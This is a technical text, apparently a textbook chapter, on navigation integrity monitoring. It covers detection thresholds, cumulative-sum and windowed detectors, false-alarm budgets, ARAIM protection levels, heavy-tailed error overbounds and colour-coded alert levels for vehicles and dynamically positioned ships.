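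Engineers often plot the share of faults detected against the false-alarm probability, with one point for each threshold. The Neyman-Pearson rule gives the highest curve that the evidence allows. For a six-sigma fault, the curve reaches 84% detection at a false-alarm probability of only six in ten million. The curve for a two-sigma fault is much lower. A three-sigma threshold detects 16% of such faults per test, and detecting half of them means lowering the threshold to two sigma. With no shift at all, the curve is a diagonal line, the same as for a monitor that raises alarms at random.

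### From one test to an hour of tests

At a three-sigma threshold, each test has a 0.27% chance of raising a false alarm. Ten tests a second add up to 36,000 an hour, which produces the roughly 97 false alarms an hour shown in the table. That is too many for a monitor on a drone.

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours. That allows one in 36 million tests, and the threshold has to rise to about 5.55 sigma. For a single test to miss a fault only once in a thousand times, the centre of the shifted curve must lie another 3.09 sigma beyond the threshold:

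$$\mu = 5.55 + 3.09 \approx 8.6$$

At the three-sigma threshold, the monitor can reliably catch a shift of 6.1 standard deviations. For the drone whose estimate uses a satellite receiver and whose monitor uses a camera, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 2.06 m. The higher threshold therefore raises the smallest fault that the monitor can reliably catch in one test from 12.5 m to 17.8 m, but it cuts the false-alarm rate by a factor of almost 100,000.

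That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the gaps following the bell curve far out in its tails. If one gap in 10,000 came from a curve three times as wide, perhaps because a signal bounced off a building, the false alarm rate at three sigma would barely change, from 97 an hour to 98. At 5.55 sigma, it would rise from one every 1,000 hours to one every four hours. An engineer who checked the noise model by counting three-sigma alarms would find nothing wrong with it.

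### When successive errors resemble each other

Navigation errors often change slowly, so tests a tenth of a second apart measure nearly the same error. Models of satellite range errors often use a time constant of about 100 seconds. If the drone's gap had a similar time constant, an average of 97 tests an hour would still exceed three sigma, because the probability for each test is the same as before. But the alarms would arrive in bursts, roughly one an hour with about a hundred tests over the threshold in each, and the crew would experience each burst as one false alarm.

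Designers who start from a requirement for a whole operation have to convert it into a limit for each test. Joerger, Racelis and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, derive alert thresholds for a satellite receiver from the permitted risk of losing continuity. For an approach to 200 feet, that risk is 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. If half of it goes to the vertical direction and the receiver tests once a second, each test would be allowed a fifteenth of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, if errors were independent.

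A common shortcut counts the independent tests by dividing the period by the time constant. Fifteen seconds is much shorter than 100, so the shortcut counts one independent test and allows every test the full 4 × 10⁻⁶. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, showed that this allowance is too high by simulating the probability of an alarm at each moment, given that none has occurred so far. The correct allowance was about five times the figure for independent errors, or a third of the shortcut's figure.

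The mistake changes the threshold only modestly. For a single two-sided test, the three allowances give thresholds of about 5.15 sigma (independent errors), 4.83 (correct) and 4.61 (shortcut). In Dunik and Orejas's simulations, the shortcut made the largest vertical protection level about 30 cm too small, and a service that seemed available 99% of the time was really available 98.6% of the time.

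Correlation matters much more for missed faults. With the 5.55-sigma threshold, one test misses a lasting five-sigma fault 71% of the time. If the errors were independent, 60 tests in six seconds would all miss it about once in a billion times. If the error hardly changes in six seconds, the 60 tests amount to little more than one, and the monitor still misses the fault about 70% of the time. A cautious designer using a plain threshold therefore counts every test when budgeting for false alarms and only one when budgeting for missed faults.

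Yan and colleagues point out that the integrity risk of an entire operation needs the same care, because a vehicle is exposed to the danger many times. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* found more than 1,700 effectively independent samples in its case study, even after allowing for correlation. The resulting stricter budget for each sample reduced service availability.

### Several alarms in a row

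Most practical monitors combine several tests before they act. The simplest way is a persistence rule, such as requiring three alarms in a row. ArduPilot's failsafe uses this kind of rule, waiting a full second before acting.

Requiring three successive tests to exceed three sigma helps a lot if the errors are independent. The chance that three successive healthy tests all do so is $0.0027^3$, or about 2 in 100 million. At ten tests a second, that is one false alarm per 1,400 hours, slightly better than the single test at 5.55 sigma. The three-test rule also catches a 6.4-sigma fault with its first three tests 999 times in 1,000, whereas a fault must reach 8.6 sigma for the single test to catch it that reliably. The two extra tests take 0.2 seconds.

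The calculation does not hold when errors are correlated over time. If a healthy system's first test exceeds the threshold because of an error that lasts 100 seconds, the next two very probably will too, so the rule removes few false alarms. Waiting helps only if it lasts about as long as the error takes to change, and a time-to-alert of a few seconds does not allow that.

Averaging over a window uses the data more fully, because tests just below the threshold also count. The average of $n$ independent values has $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the spread of a single value, so the smallest fault the monitor can reliably catch shrinks from 8.6 sigma to $8.6/\sqrt{n}$ sigma. At ten tests a second, that is 2.7 sigma for a one-second window and 1.1 sigma for a six-second window. Averaging works only for noise that changes within the window. If an error has a 100-second time constant, averaging for six seconds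 reduces its spread by only 1%.

A longer window also takes longer to fill with faulty data. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) counts any detection after the time-to-alert as a missed fault. Egea-Roca and colleagues simulated reflected satellite signals with one sample per second and a time-to-alert of six seconds, running each setting a million times. At the same false-alarm probability, a moving window exactly as long as the time-to-alert missed fewer faults than a single-sample test or the cumulative sum described below. That window uses every sample that can arrive in time and gives no weight to older ones. They did not prove that it is the best possible rule, which was an open problem for limits longer than one sample.

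In a vehicle, the window must be shorter than the time-to-alert, because the warning also has to reach whoever acts on it and take effect.

### Page's cumulative sum

A fixed window suits a fault that appears suddenly and has to be caught by a deadline. For a fault that grows slowly, the designer doesn't know in advance how far back to look. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, published in 1954, in effect chooses the starting point from the data. It is the CUSUM already introduced for a withheld sensor, with $k$ now standing for the disagreement to ignore at each step:

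$$g_n = \max(0,\; g_{n-1} + t_n - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } g_n > h$$

While the estimator is working properly, subtracting $k$ pulls the sum down, and the lower limit of zero prevents past evidence of good health from accumulating. If the average of $t$ rises above $k$, the sum starts to climb.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard way to choose the two settings. The best $k$ is half the shift that the designer most wants to catch. For a given time between false alarms, this choice gives the shortest delay for that shift. The limit $h$ then follows from the permitted false-alarm rate. For independent errors, the average number of tests between false alarms in one direction is approximately

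$$N_0 \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 14$, this gives an average of 7.7 million tests between false alarms, or 3.9 million when both directions are monitored. At one test a second, monitoring both directions produces one false alarm per 1,070 hours on average.

Now apply these settings to the drift of 2 cm per second that the innovation test could hardly see. The withheld reference had 2 m of noise, and the gap to it grew by about 0.01 sigma per second. The run below leaves out the random noise:

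| Time since the drift began | Position error | Gap $t$ | Cumulative sum $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.0 m | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 80 s | 1.4 m | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| 100 s | 1.8 m | 0.90 | 8.3 |
| 113 s | 2.1 m | 1.03 | 14.4, alarm |

The alarm comes when the gap is only about one sigma, a level that tests exceed a third of the time even when nothing is wrong. A single test with about the same false-alarm rate needs a threshold of 5.1 sigma. It would typically sound after a little over five minutes, when the error is about 6 m and a chance burst of noise pushes the gap over the threshold.

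Suppose the drone is landing on the pad with the 3 m alert limit. The time-to-alert starts when the error passes that limit, 159 seconds into the drift. In the noise-free run, the cumulative sum raises its alarm 46 seconds before that. The single test usually raises its alarm more than two and a half minutes too late.

The next table compares the four methods' approximate average delays in detecting a fault that appears suddenly and stays. Tests run ten times a second, errors are independent, and each method is set to give at most about one false alarm per 1,000 hours. For the cumulative sum, that means $k = 0.5$ and $h = 16.3$.

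| Size of fault | Single test at 5.55 sigma | Three in a row above 3 sigma | Six-second average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.4 s | 3.3 s |
| 2 sigma | 9 minutes | 30 s | 2.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 3 sigma | 19 s | 1.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 6 sigma | 0.15 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |

The single-value test is fastest only for the large fault. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, finds the same pattern and notes that engineers often run a single-value test and a cumulative sum side by side. It also describes a useful setting for restarts, which is to begin the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. This cuts the average delay for a one-sigma fault from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 samples to 430. A monitor could use this setting after the estimator has reset its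 position, while the new position is still unverified.

However, a detector with a shorter average delay can miss a deadline more often. For the one-sigma fault and a six-second limit, the window misses at most 1.4% of faults. The cumulative sum is faster on average but late in roughly 2 to 3% of cases, which agrees with what Egea-Roca and colleagues found.

Correlated errors also make the cumulative sum raise false alarms more often. In an example from Bourazas, settings that should produce one false alarm per 200 samples produce one per 38 when each error carries over half of the one before. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and add up only the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but reduces sensitivity, because the prediction also absorbs part of a lasting fault. In the same example, a one-sigma shift would then look like 0.58 sigma.

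### How many alarms are real?

Even a monitor with few false alarms can produce mostly false alarms, because real faults are rare. Suppose a drone has one real fault per 10,000 hours, its monitor catches every one, and it raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there are 100 false alarms and one real one:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{1}{1 + 100} \approx 1\%$$

If the monitor missed half the faults, the figure would fall to 0.5%. Even if it caught every fault, the figure could exceed 1% only with fewer false alarms or less reliable equipment.

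An alarm still raises the probability that a fault began in a particular minute from one in 600,000 to about one in 100. An automatic system can respond to the hundredth alarm exactly as it did to the first, but people usually don't. Some crews, for example, have learned to distrust terrain warnings after false ones. A monitor that relies on a human response therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate than one chosen only by weighing the harm from missed faults against the harm from false alarms.

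For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per 10,000 hours. At ten independent tests a second, this means raising the threshold from 5.1 to 5.9 sigma, again assuming Gaussian tails. The smallest fault the monitor can reliably detect also grows by 0.8 sigma.

### What each mistake costs

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely where it is. Suppose a needless stop costs €2 in lost work, a missed fault costs €2,000 in damaged shelving, and a six-sigma fault occurs once per 1,000 hours. Count one independent test per second, and assume that the robot hits the shelf unless the first test after the fault catches it. The expected cost over 1,000 hours is then

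$$\text{cost} = C_F \cdot N \cdot 2Q(T) + C_M \cdot \Phi(T - \mu)$$

where $C_F$ and $C_M$ are the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault, and $N$ is the 3.6 million tests.

| Threshold | Needless stops | Faults missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 9,720 | 0.13% | €19,440 |
| 4 sigma | 228 | 2.3% | €502 |
| 4.5 sigma | 24 | 6.7% | €183 |
| 5 sigma | 2 | 16% | €321 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold directly:

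$$T^* = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2N C_F}{C_M}$$

For the robot, this threshold is just under 4.5 sigma. Missing one fault in 15 is acceptable here because faults are rare and a collision costs little, but it wouldn't be if people worked in the same aisles.

If a missed fault is 10,000 times as harmful as before and the harm from a needless stop is unchanged, the best threshold falls to just under three sigma, with about eleven false alarms an hour. That rate might be acceptable for a robot in an otherwise empty test hall.

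An aircraft on approach can't stop, and breaking off the approach carries its own risks, so missed faults and false alarms both do much more harm than they do with the robot. But if both harms are 10,000 times greater, their ratio stays the same and so does the best threshold. The aircraft would still miss 6.7% of such faults. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, and neither is acceptable here.

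Aviation therefore limits false alarms and missed faults separately instead of trading one off against the other. In the procedure Egea-Roca and colleagues describe, the designer sets the threshold to keep false alarms within their limit, then checks whether the probability of a missed fault is within its own. If it isn't, the system declares the monitor unavailable. The aircraft then may not begin an operation that depends on the monitor, so poor evidence prevents an approach instead of making it more dangerous.

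### When only better evidence helps

A less noisy reference reduces both errors at once by moving the two bell curves further apart. If the robot's reference were half as noisy, the same fault would be 12 sigma instead of six, and the best threshold would be 6.7 sigma. If the noise followed the bell curves exactly, the monitor would then miss fewer than one fault in ten million and almost never raise a false alarm. Real noise has heavier tails, so both error rates would be higher than this, but they would still fall sharply. Taking more independent measurements within the time-to-alert has a similar effect.

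A monitor can sometimes be improved by combining the same evidence better. Nam, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*, simulated a road vehicle with GPS and a faulty inertial unit. An earlier monitor raised an alarm if any one innovation was too large. Theirs weights the innovations by how much each would move the position. They derived this combination with the Neyman-Pearson rule, minimising integrity risk under a fixed false-alarm limit. With the same innovations and the same false-alarm limit, the smallest vertical alert limit that met an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ fell from 48.3 m to 28.9 m. Only the new monitor would therefore meet the 35 m limit for an aircraft approach to 200 feet.

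Neither a better formula nor a better threshold helps against a common-cause fault that shifts both sides equally, because $\mu$ is then zero.

Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a similar case from a 2024 trial in Norway. False satellite signals slowly pulled a receiver's clock about a millisecond away from the true time, while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better. A cumulative-sum test that relied on the receiver's own clock sounded only when the error had reached 993 microseconds, almost its full size. Such a test never sounds if the shift at each step stays below $k$, and the shift stays small when the reference follows the false signals.

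A second check compared the clock errors implied by the different satellites, using a simple five-sigma threshold of 110 nanoseconds. The differences crossed that threshold after about 17 minutes, about four minutes before the attackers finished shifting the clock. The check worked because the false signals did not agree perfectly with one another, so a more careful attacker would have left it less to detect.

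## How large an error can still slip past the monitor?

When no alarm sounds, the disagreement the monitor measures is below the threshold, but the estimate could still be wrong. The protection level is a limit on how large that error could be. It is calculated by adding the largest effect of a fault that the test would let through to the ordinary error of the measurements that are still trusted.

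### One suspect at a time

Take the three beacons that measure a vehicle's position along a street, each with 1 m of noise. The full solution $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all three. Suppose beacon $k$ might be faulty. The average of the other two, $\hat{x}_k$, is a solution that this fault cannot affect. If $x$ is the true position, the error of the full solution splits into two parts:

$$\hat{x}_0 - x = (\hat{x}_0 - \hat{x}_k) + (\hat{x}_k - x)$$

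The monitor can calculate the first part, which is the solution separation. If it exceeds a threshold $T_k$, the monitor raises an alarm, so without an alarm it is at most $T_k$. Nobody can observe the second part, but it comes only from healthy beacons, so its spread is known. In the form that Nam and colleagues use, the bound is

$$PL_k = T_k + K_{\mathrm{md}}\,\sigma_k, \qquad T_k = K_{\mathrm{fa}}\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_0^2}$$

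$PL_k$ is the protection level against a fault in beacon $k$. The standard deviations of the full and reduced solutions are $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_k$. Both solutions use the same healthy beacons, so the variance of their difference is $\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_0^2$. $K_{\mathrm{fa}}$ is the number of standard deviations that keeps false alarms within their budget, and $K_{\mathrm{md}}$ is the number that keeps the risk from missed faults within its budget.

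With three beacons, $\sigma_0$ is 0.58 m and $\sigma_k$ is 0.71 m, so the separation has a standard deviation of 0.41 m. If the operator accepts three false alarms per million rounds of testing, one for each beacon, then $K_{\mathrm{fa}}$ is 4.89 and the threshold is 2.0 m.

For missed faults, say that each beacon is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and that the total permitted risk is 10⁻⁷. Split this equally between four cases: no fault, or a fault in one of the three beacons. Each case gets 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Given a fault, the second part of the error may then exceed its bound once in 4,000 times, which makes $K_{\mathrm{md}}$ 3.48. The protection level is

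$$PL_k = 2.0 + 3.48 \times 0.71 \approx 4.5\ \text{m}$$

The formula does not include the size of the fault, because a large fault triggers the alarm and a small one cannot move the average far. Without noise, one beacon could be wrong by up to 6 m before the alarm sounded, which would shift the average by up to 2 m. The other 2.5 m allows for noise in the two healthy beacons.

The protection level doesn't depend on the readings, so an operator can predict it before a trip from the beacons' positions and assumed noise.

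### Adding up the ways to fail

Giving each case an equal share of the risk is convenient but wasteful. A more exact method adds up the risk from every case and finds the bound at which the total equals the permitted risk $I$:

$$2Q\!\left(\frac{PL}{\sigma_0}\right) + \sum_k p_k\,Q\!\left(\frac{PL - T_k}{\sigma_k}\right) + P_{\mathrm{nm}} = I$$

$Q$ is again the area under the bell curve to the right of a value. The first term is the chance that ordinary noise alone pushes the error past the bound in either direction. In the sum, $p_k$ is the prior probability of fault $k$, its probability before anyone looks at the data. Each $p_k$ is multiplied by the chance that the error exceeds the bound if that fault is present and no alarm sounds. The last term, $P_{\mathrm{nm}}$, is the total probability of faults that the monitor does not test for.

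If $P_{\mathrm{nm}}$ were zero, the beacons' protection level would be 4.4 m. But two beacons could fail at once. There are three possible pairs, and each has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing together if the faults are independent. No test in this example covers these double faults, and the resulting error could be any size, so their whole probability counts as risk. That uses 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget and raises the protection level back to 4.5 m.

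If unmonitored faults use up the entire budget, no protection level satisfies the equation, and the monitor has to test for more combinations of faults. Extra sources make this more likely because they add combinations. Six beacons form 15 pairs, and the probability that both beacons in a pair are faulty totals 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ across all pairs, which exceeds the budget. But six beacons also make it possible to test every pair. Doing so lowers the protection level to 2.6 m, so the drone that needed a bound below 3 m to land could use six such beacons, but not three.

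### Advanced RAIM

Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (ARAIM) extends RAIM to several constellations, two signal frequencies and simultaneous faults. In July 2010, the United States and the European Union set up a joint group to study it, according to the WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*.

The receiver gets its assumptions from outside, as *integrity support data*. These include each satellite's normal error, the largest constant bias to expect, and the rates and average durations of faults. The prior probability of a fault is its rate multiplied by its average duration, so it rises when a constellation has faults more often or takes longer to announce them.

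Blanch (2018) gives example values for horizontal guidance. The probability that a satellite is faulty is 10⁻⁵ for GPS and 10⁻⁴ for Galileo, the European constellation. The probability of a constellation-wide fault is 10⁻⁸ for GPS and 10⁻⁴ for Galileo. With a total budget of 10⁻⁷, the receiver can leave a GPS-wide fault unmonitored, but it must be able to calculate a safe position without Galileo.

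Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, describe the steps. The receiver

1. calculates the normal error of each measurement;
2. adds fault combinations to its list until the probability of those left out is small enough;
3. decides which satellites or constellations it might exclude;
4. tests whether the measurements agree, and looks for a consistent subset if they don't;
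5. solves the risk equation for the protection level.

With the proposed default data, the equation has about 100 terms. It also subtracts an allowance for constant biases from each margin and accounts for the length of the operation. An approach is assigned 150 seconds and the time-to-alert is six seconds, so Blanch and colleagues divide the risk budget among at most 25 moments. Dividing the budget the same way would widen the three-beacon bound from 4.5 to 5.0 m.

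Exclusion also makes integrity harder to guarantee, because a receiver that can drop a faulty satellite and continue has several possible final solutions, and the worst error might occur in any of them. The receiver must divide the integrity budget among these solutions before it sees the measurements.

Even a valid protection level may not be enough for a landing. The joint group's *WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) warns that ARAIM could leave fairly large errors undetected while still protecting the 35 m vertical limit. It therefore adds a test for the approach to 200 feet, which requires that a sufficiently probable fault that raises no alarm must not cause a vertical error above 15 m, ignoring noise. In the beacon example, the 2 m threshold corresponds to this 15 m limit.

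ARAIM is only now approaching service. At an ICAO workshop in September, Berz (2026), in *Advanced RAIM*, projected initial horizontal service around 2026 and vertical guidance around 2030. The first service would use fixed default data tied to the constellation operators' commitments. Later, the satellites would broadcast updated values, which analysts would review monthly.

### When the assumptions are wrong

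The protection level is sensitive to fault rates, as the beacon example shows. If each beacon were faulty with a probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, single faults alone would raise the protection level only from 4.4 to 4.8 m. But the probability of a double fault would rise a hundredfold to 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 30 times the whole budget. The monitor would then have to test pairs of beacons as well, and the protection level would rise to 5.9 m.

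Whether faults are independent matters just as much. If the fault probability stays at the original 10⁻⁴ but 1% of beacon faults strike two beacons together, double faults again have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and a monitor that multiplied the individual probabilities would underestimate it. *Jackknife ARAIM* describes a real case from 2002, when a wrong ionospheric correction gave several GPS satellites range errors of up to 16 m between 28 May and 2 June.

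Ordinary noise can be correlated too. If the three beacons' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 4.5 m bound would allow about seven times the permitted risk, even with unchanged fault rates.

A long operating record makes fault rates easier to estimate. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* (2023) uses GPS data from 2008 onwards and Galileo data from 2020. In *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso found two satellite faults in five years, far fewer than Galileo's commitment allows. Using a different error limit of 25.04 m added two more, one of which lasted over six hours. Even with good records, then, the fault rate depends on the limit analysts choose to separate faults from large normal errors.

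### Heavy tails

The third assumption is about the shape of normal errors. Real errors often have *heavy tails*, which means very large values occur more often than a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) predicts. To be safe, engineers replace the real distribution with an *overbound*, a distribution that assigns at least as much probability to errors larger than any given size. They usually choose a Gaussian because Gaussian errors are easy to combine.

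A few extreme errors can make that bell curve very wide. *Jackknife ARAIM* analyses satellite orbit and clock errors from 2020 to 2022. The errors of one Galileo satellite, GSAT0206, had a standard deviation of only 0.28 m, but the largest was 26 m. Their Gaussian overbound needs a standard deviation of 5.3 m, 19 times the actual one. The overbound's standard deviation averages 5.6 m across the Galileo satellites and 1.7 m for GPS, although Galileo's errors are usually smaller.

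The paper's alternative fits two bell curves to the errors. For GSAT0206, the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.24 m and describes nearly 99% of the errors, while the wide one, at 6.9 m, describes the rest. The overbound follows the narrow curve near the centre and the wide one in the tails. Because the protection level applies to the position, the overbound must stay conservative when the receiver combines errors from several satellites, and it does.

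### The jackknife test

The *jackknife* is a statistical method that leaves out one observation at a time. Its first version for satellite faults, published in 2025, assumed a single faulty measurement. The 2026 method also covers simultaneous faults. For a single suspect, it predicts the measurement from all the others and takes the difference:

$$t_k = z_k - \hat{z}_k$$

For the faulty beacon in the earlier example, $t_k$ is the 6.75 m gap between its reading and the average of the other two. The method derives the distribution of $t_k$ from the overbounds of the individual errors, whatever their shape, and uses it to set the threshold. It divides the false-alarm budget equally among all the fault hypotheses. This is safe, but it makes the thresholds higher than necessary because the tests overlap.

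When several measurements are suspect, the method leaves them all out and calculates their differences from the predictions. It then combines the differences to calculate how far the suspects move the position east, north and up, and each direction has its own threshold. To get the protection level, the method multiplies each single-suspect threshold by that measurement's effect on the position, then adds the possible error of the remaining solution. For the beacons, the threshold on $t_k$ is 6.0 m and each beacon has a weight of one third, which gives the same 2.0 m as before.

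The evaluation simulated 288 places around the world at 144 times in one day, with range errors drawn partly from the recorded data. The table gives the share of the Earth where the vertical protection level stayed below 35 m for the stated fraction of the time:

| Constellations | Required availability | Gaussian overbound | Two-part overbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 95% | 15% | 89% |
| GPS and Galileo | 95% | 0% | 63% |
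| GPS | 99.5% | 0% | 8% |
| GPS and Galileo | 99.5% | 0% | 4% |

Adding Galileo reduced coverage in every row where coverage was above zero without it. Its wide overbounds and the extra fault hypotheses outweighed the benefit of more satellites.

These figures are much less favourable than those in earlier studies, which found that GPS and Galileo together could support such approaches worldwide. One of those studies assumed a Galileo error of 0.96 m. The much larger value in the new paper is close to the 6 m in Galileo's service definition, but it may reflect events that other analysts would class as faults. For example, GSAT0206's 26 m error would count as a fault under the 25.04 m limit. Moving such events from the error model to the fault list would narrow the overbound, but ARAIM would then have to cover them through its fault hypotheses.

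The improvement in the table comes from the error model, not the jackknife test, since ordinary solution separation gave identical protection levels with the same two-part overbounds. The jackknife test does reduce computing time. With GPS alone, it cut the median calculation on a laptop from 4.1 to 1.7 seconds, but with both constellations the time fell only from 63 to 60 seconds, which is far too slow to repeat within a six-second time-to-alert. The method also raises alarms without excluding the faulty satellites, so it does not yet account for the effect of excluding the wrong one.

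### Filters that remember

All these bounds use measurements from a single moment. A Kalman filter also carries the effects of old measurements, including faulty ones. For a scalar filter with gain $K$, a series of measurement faults $f_n$ leaves an error of

$$b_n = (1-K)\,b_{n-1} + K f_n$$

The filter's present error depends on every fault since it started. To bound that error, a designer has to find the most harmful sequence of faults that would not trigger the alarm, and this sequence can change with each new measurement. Solution separation avoids that search but needs a second filter that has never used the suspect sensor, so a hundred fault hypotheses could require a hundred extra filters.

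Ordinary noise also becomes harder to bound when it is correlated over time. In a filter with a gain of 0.1 and one measurement per second, 1 m of independent noise contributes 0.23 m to the estimate's standard deviation. If the noise has a time constant of 100 seconds, it contributes 0.96 m, because successive errors no longer cancel. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* that slowly varying errors in urban driving tests left a bound based only on covariance with no margin.

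Engineers can build overbounds for time-correlated noise, but the rigorous versions require Gaussian errors whose statistics stay constant for as long as those errors affect the filter's estimate. Julien, Bryant and colleagues point out in *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity* that reflected signals on a road clearly violate both conditions. A car passing a tall building can go from clean signals to reflected ones within a second, while both still affect its filter's estimate.

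Nam and colleagues avoid the second filter for faults in the sensors that drive the prediction step, such as an inertial unit. An inertial fault doesn't affect the current satellite measurements, however long it has lasted, so a position calculated from them alone can serve as the fault-free solution. Nam and colleagues prove that comparing this position with the filter's estimate is equivalent to using their weighted combination of innovations.

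In simulations of a road vehicle using GPS alone, this shortcut's protection level was 10.9% (2.2 m) wider to the east and 2.5% wider to the north than that of a full second filter. With Galileo added, the horizontal difference shrank to 2% or less, but the vertical bound was still 24.5% (3.7 m) wider, even with a barometric altimeter. The shortcut took 7 microseconds per update with GPS alone, compared with 70 for the full filter. In the largest configuration, the full filter took almost 12 times as long as the shortcut.

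The shortcut works because the satellite measurements are healthy under this hypothesis. It can't protect against faults in those measurements, so a complete monitor would need another method for those faults.

### Can robots use these bounds?

Robots have no equivalent of the satellite operators' fault records. *IM-GIV* (2024), a study of combined satellite, inertial and camera navigation, assumes fault probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for a satellite, 10⁻³ for the inertial unit and 10⁻⁴ for a visual measurement, based on the quality of the hardware. Nam and colleagues roughly estimated 10⁻⁵ per hour for an inertial unit from a manufacturer's data. A single figure may not make sense for a camera, because the chance of a fault is very different in fog than on a clear day.

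The bounds may also be too wide to use. With three equally good sources and the same assumptions as for the beacons, the protection level is about 4.5 times the noise of one source. To keep it within the 0.57 m lateral limit for a car on a motorway, the noise of each source would have to be below 13 cm, or below 22 cm with six sources. For cameras, *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) met a risk of 1 in 100 but could not reliably go lower.

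A designer who doesn't know a sensor's fault rate can still compute a bound by assuming the worst. If the fault rate of one of the three beacons is unknown, the monitor can treat that beacon as always faulty and keep the 10⁻⁴ fault rate for the other two. This raises the protection level from 4.5 to 7.3 m. Leaving the doubtful beacon out of the estimate would give a tighter bound of 6.7 m, which is another reason to reserve a sensor with no track record for the monitor. Either bound might be small enough for a delivery drone in open country, but not for a car staying in its lane.

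Better error models can narrow the bound. Julien and colleagues, most of whom work for the receiver manufacturer u-blox, discard suspicious signals and fit heavy-tailed distributions to the remaining errors. They calculate the bound from one moment's measurements, without a filter. Their road data contained 112,405 usable moments, and they set the bound so that the error should exceed it about once in 100,000. That is enough data to expose a badly wrong model, but it provides little evidence about whether the method meets their target of fewer than one dangerous error in 10 million hours.

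The method also gives no satellite-based bound when the car is parked or when too many signals are bad, for example under a petrol station canopy. The car then has to rely on other sensors, as it would in a tunnel.

The objection about fault rates applies equally to a monitor without a protection level. A designer who ignores double faults in effect assigns them a probability of zero. With the risk equation, the designer at least has to write the number down. Yan and colleagues use the word *credibility* for the separate question of whether the evidence justifies a reported bound. For most robots, the evidence does not yet justify claiming a risk of 10⁻⁷. Their designers can still make a more limited claim, such as "the error is below 7.3 m unless both trusted sources fail together", and state the assumed noise and fault rates with it.

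## How should the evidence become green, yellow or red?

A bound such as "below 7.3 m unless both trusted sources fail together" is useful to an engineer, but the vehicle's control software needs a decision about whether to use the estimate. If the monitor published only a number, every program that used the position would need its own limit, and two programs could treat the same estimate differently. Most monitors therefore publish a few levels, and their designers agree in advance what the vehicle may do at each one. Green permits normal use of the estimate, yellow permits restricted use, and red forbids any use.

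A color is useful only if it changes what the vehicle may do, so yellow is unnecessary if the vehicle behaves the same way at green. Colors also discard information, because protection levels of 1 m and 4.9 m are both green under a 5 m limit. Software that chooses between routes should therefore receive the protection level as well as the color.

### One estimate, three verdicts

The basic rule compares the protection level (PL) with the alert limit. Yellow needs an alert limit of its own, because a vehicle that slows down and keeps further from obstacles can tolerate a larger error. With $AL_n$ for normal operation and $AL_r$ for restricted operation, the rule is

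$$\text{level} = \begin{cases}\text{green} & PL \le AL_n \text{ and every check passes}\\ \text{red} & PL > AL_r \text{ or a check contradicts the estimate}\\ \text{yellow} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last line covers a protection level between the two limits and weaker signs of trouble, such as the loss of one of three references.

Suppose a small autonomous ferry has a protection level of 6 m all the way across a bay. The limits here are invented:

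| Task | Normal limit | Restricted limit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing open water | 50 m | 100 m | Green |
| Following the harbour channel | 5 m | 10 m | Yellow |
| Docking | 0.5 m | 1 m | Red |

The ferry must not dock using this position, but it can still use it to go back out and wait in open water. The monitor should therefore publish "red for docking" rather than "red", because the software might otherwise discard a position the ferry needs to leave.

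A failed check has to override a small protection level, because the bound holds only while no alarm has sounded.

### Ships that hold position

In dynamic positioning, computer-controlled thrusters hold a ship over a fixed spot instead of anchors. The ship finds its position from satellite receivers, acoustic beacons on the seabed, or lasers aimed at reflectors on a platform. For ships that must survive any single active fault, IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) recommend at least three independent position references, not all of the same type. They also describe activity-specific operating guidelines, which set the limits for one job at one location.

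These guidelines usually take the form of a table with a column for each colour. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012) defines four levels for construction vessels:

| Level | Definition | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | "all systems fully functional and operating within acceptable performance limits" | Continue |
| Blue | "approaching performance limits or reportable alarm status", or a failure that leaves redundancy intact | Continue while assessing the risk |
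| Yellow | Limits reached, or a failure after which the ship keeps its position but "has lost its redundancy" | Halt work and prepare to move to a safe location |
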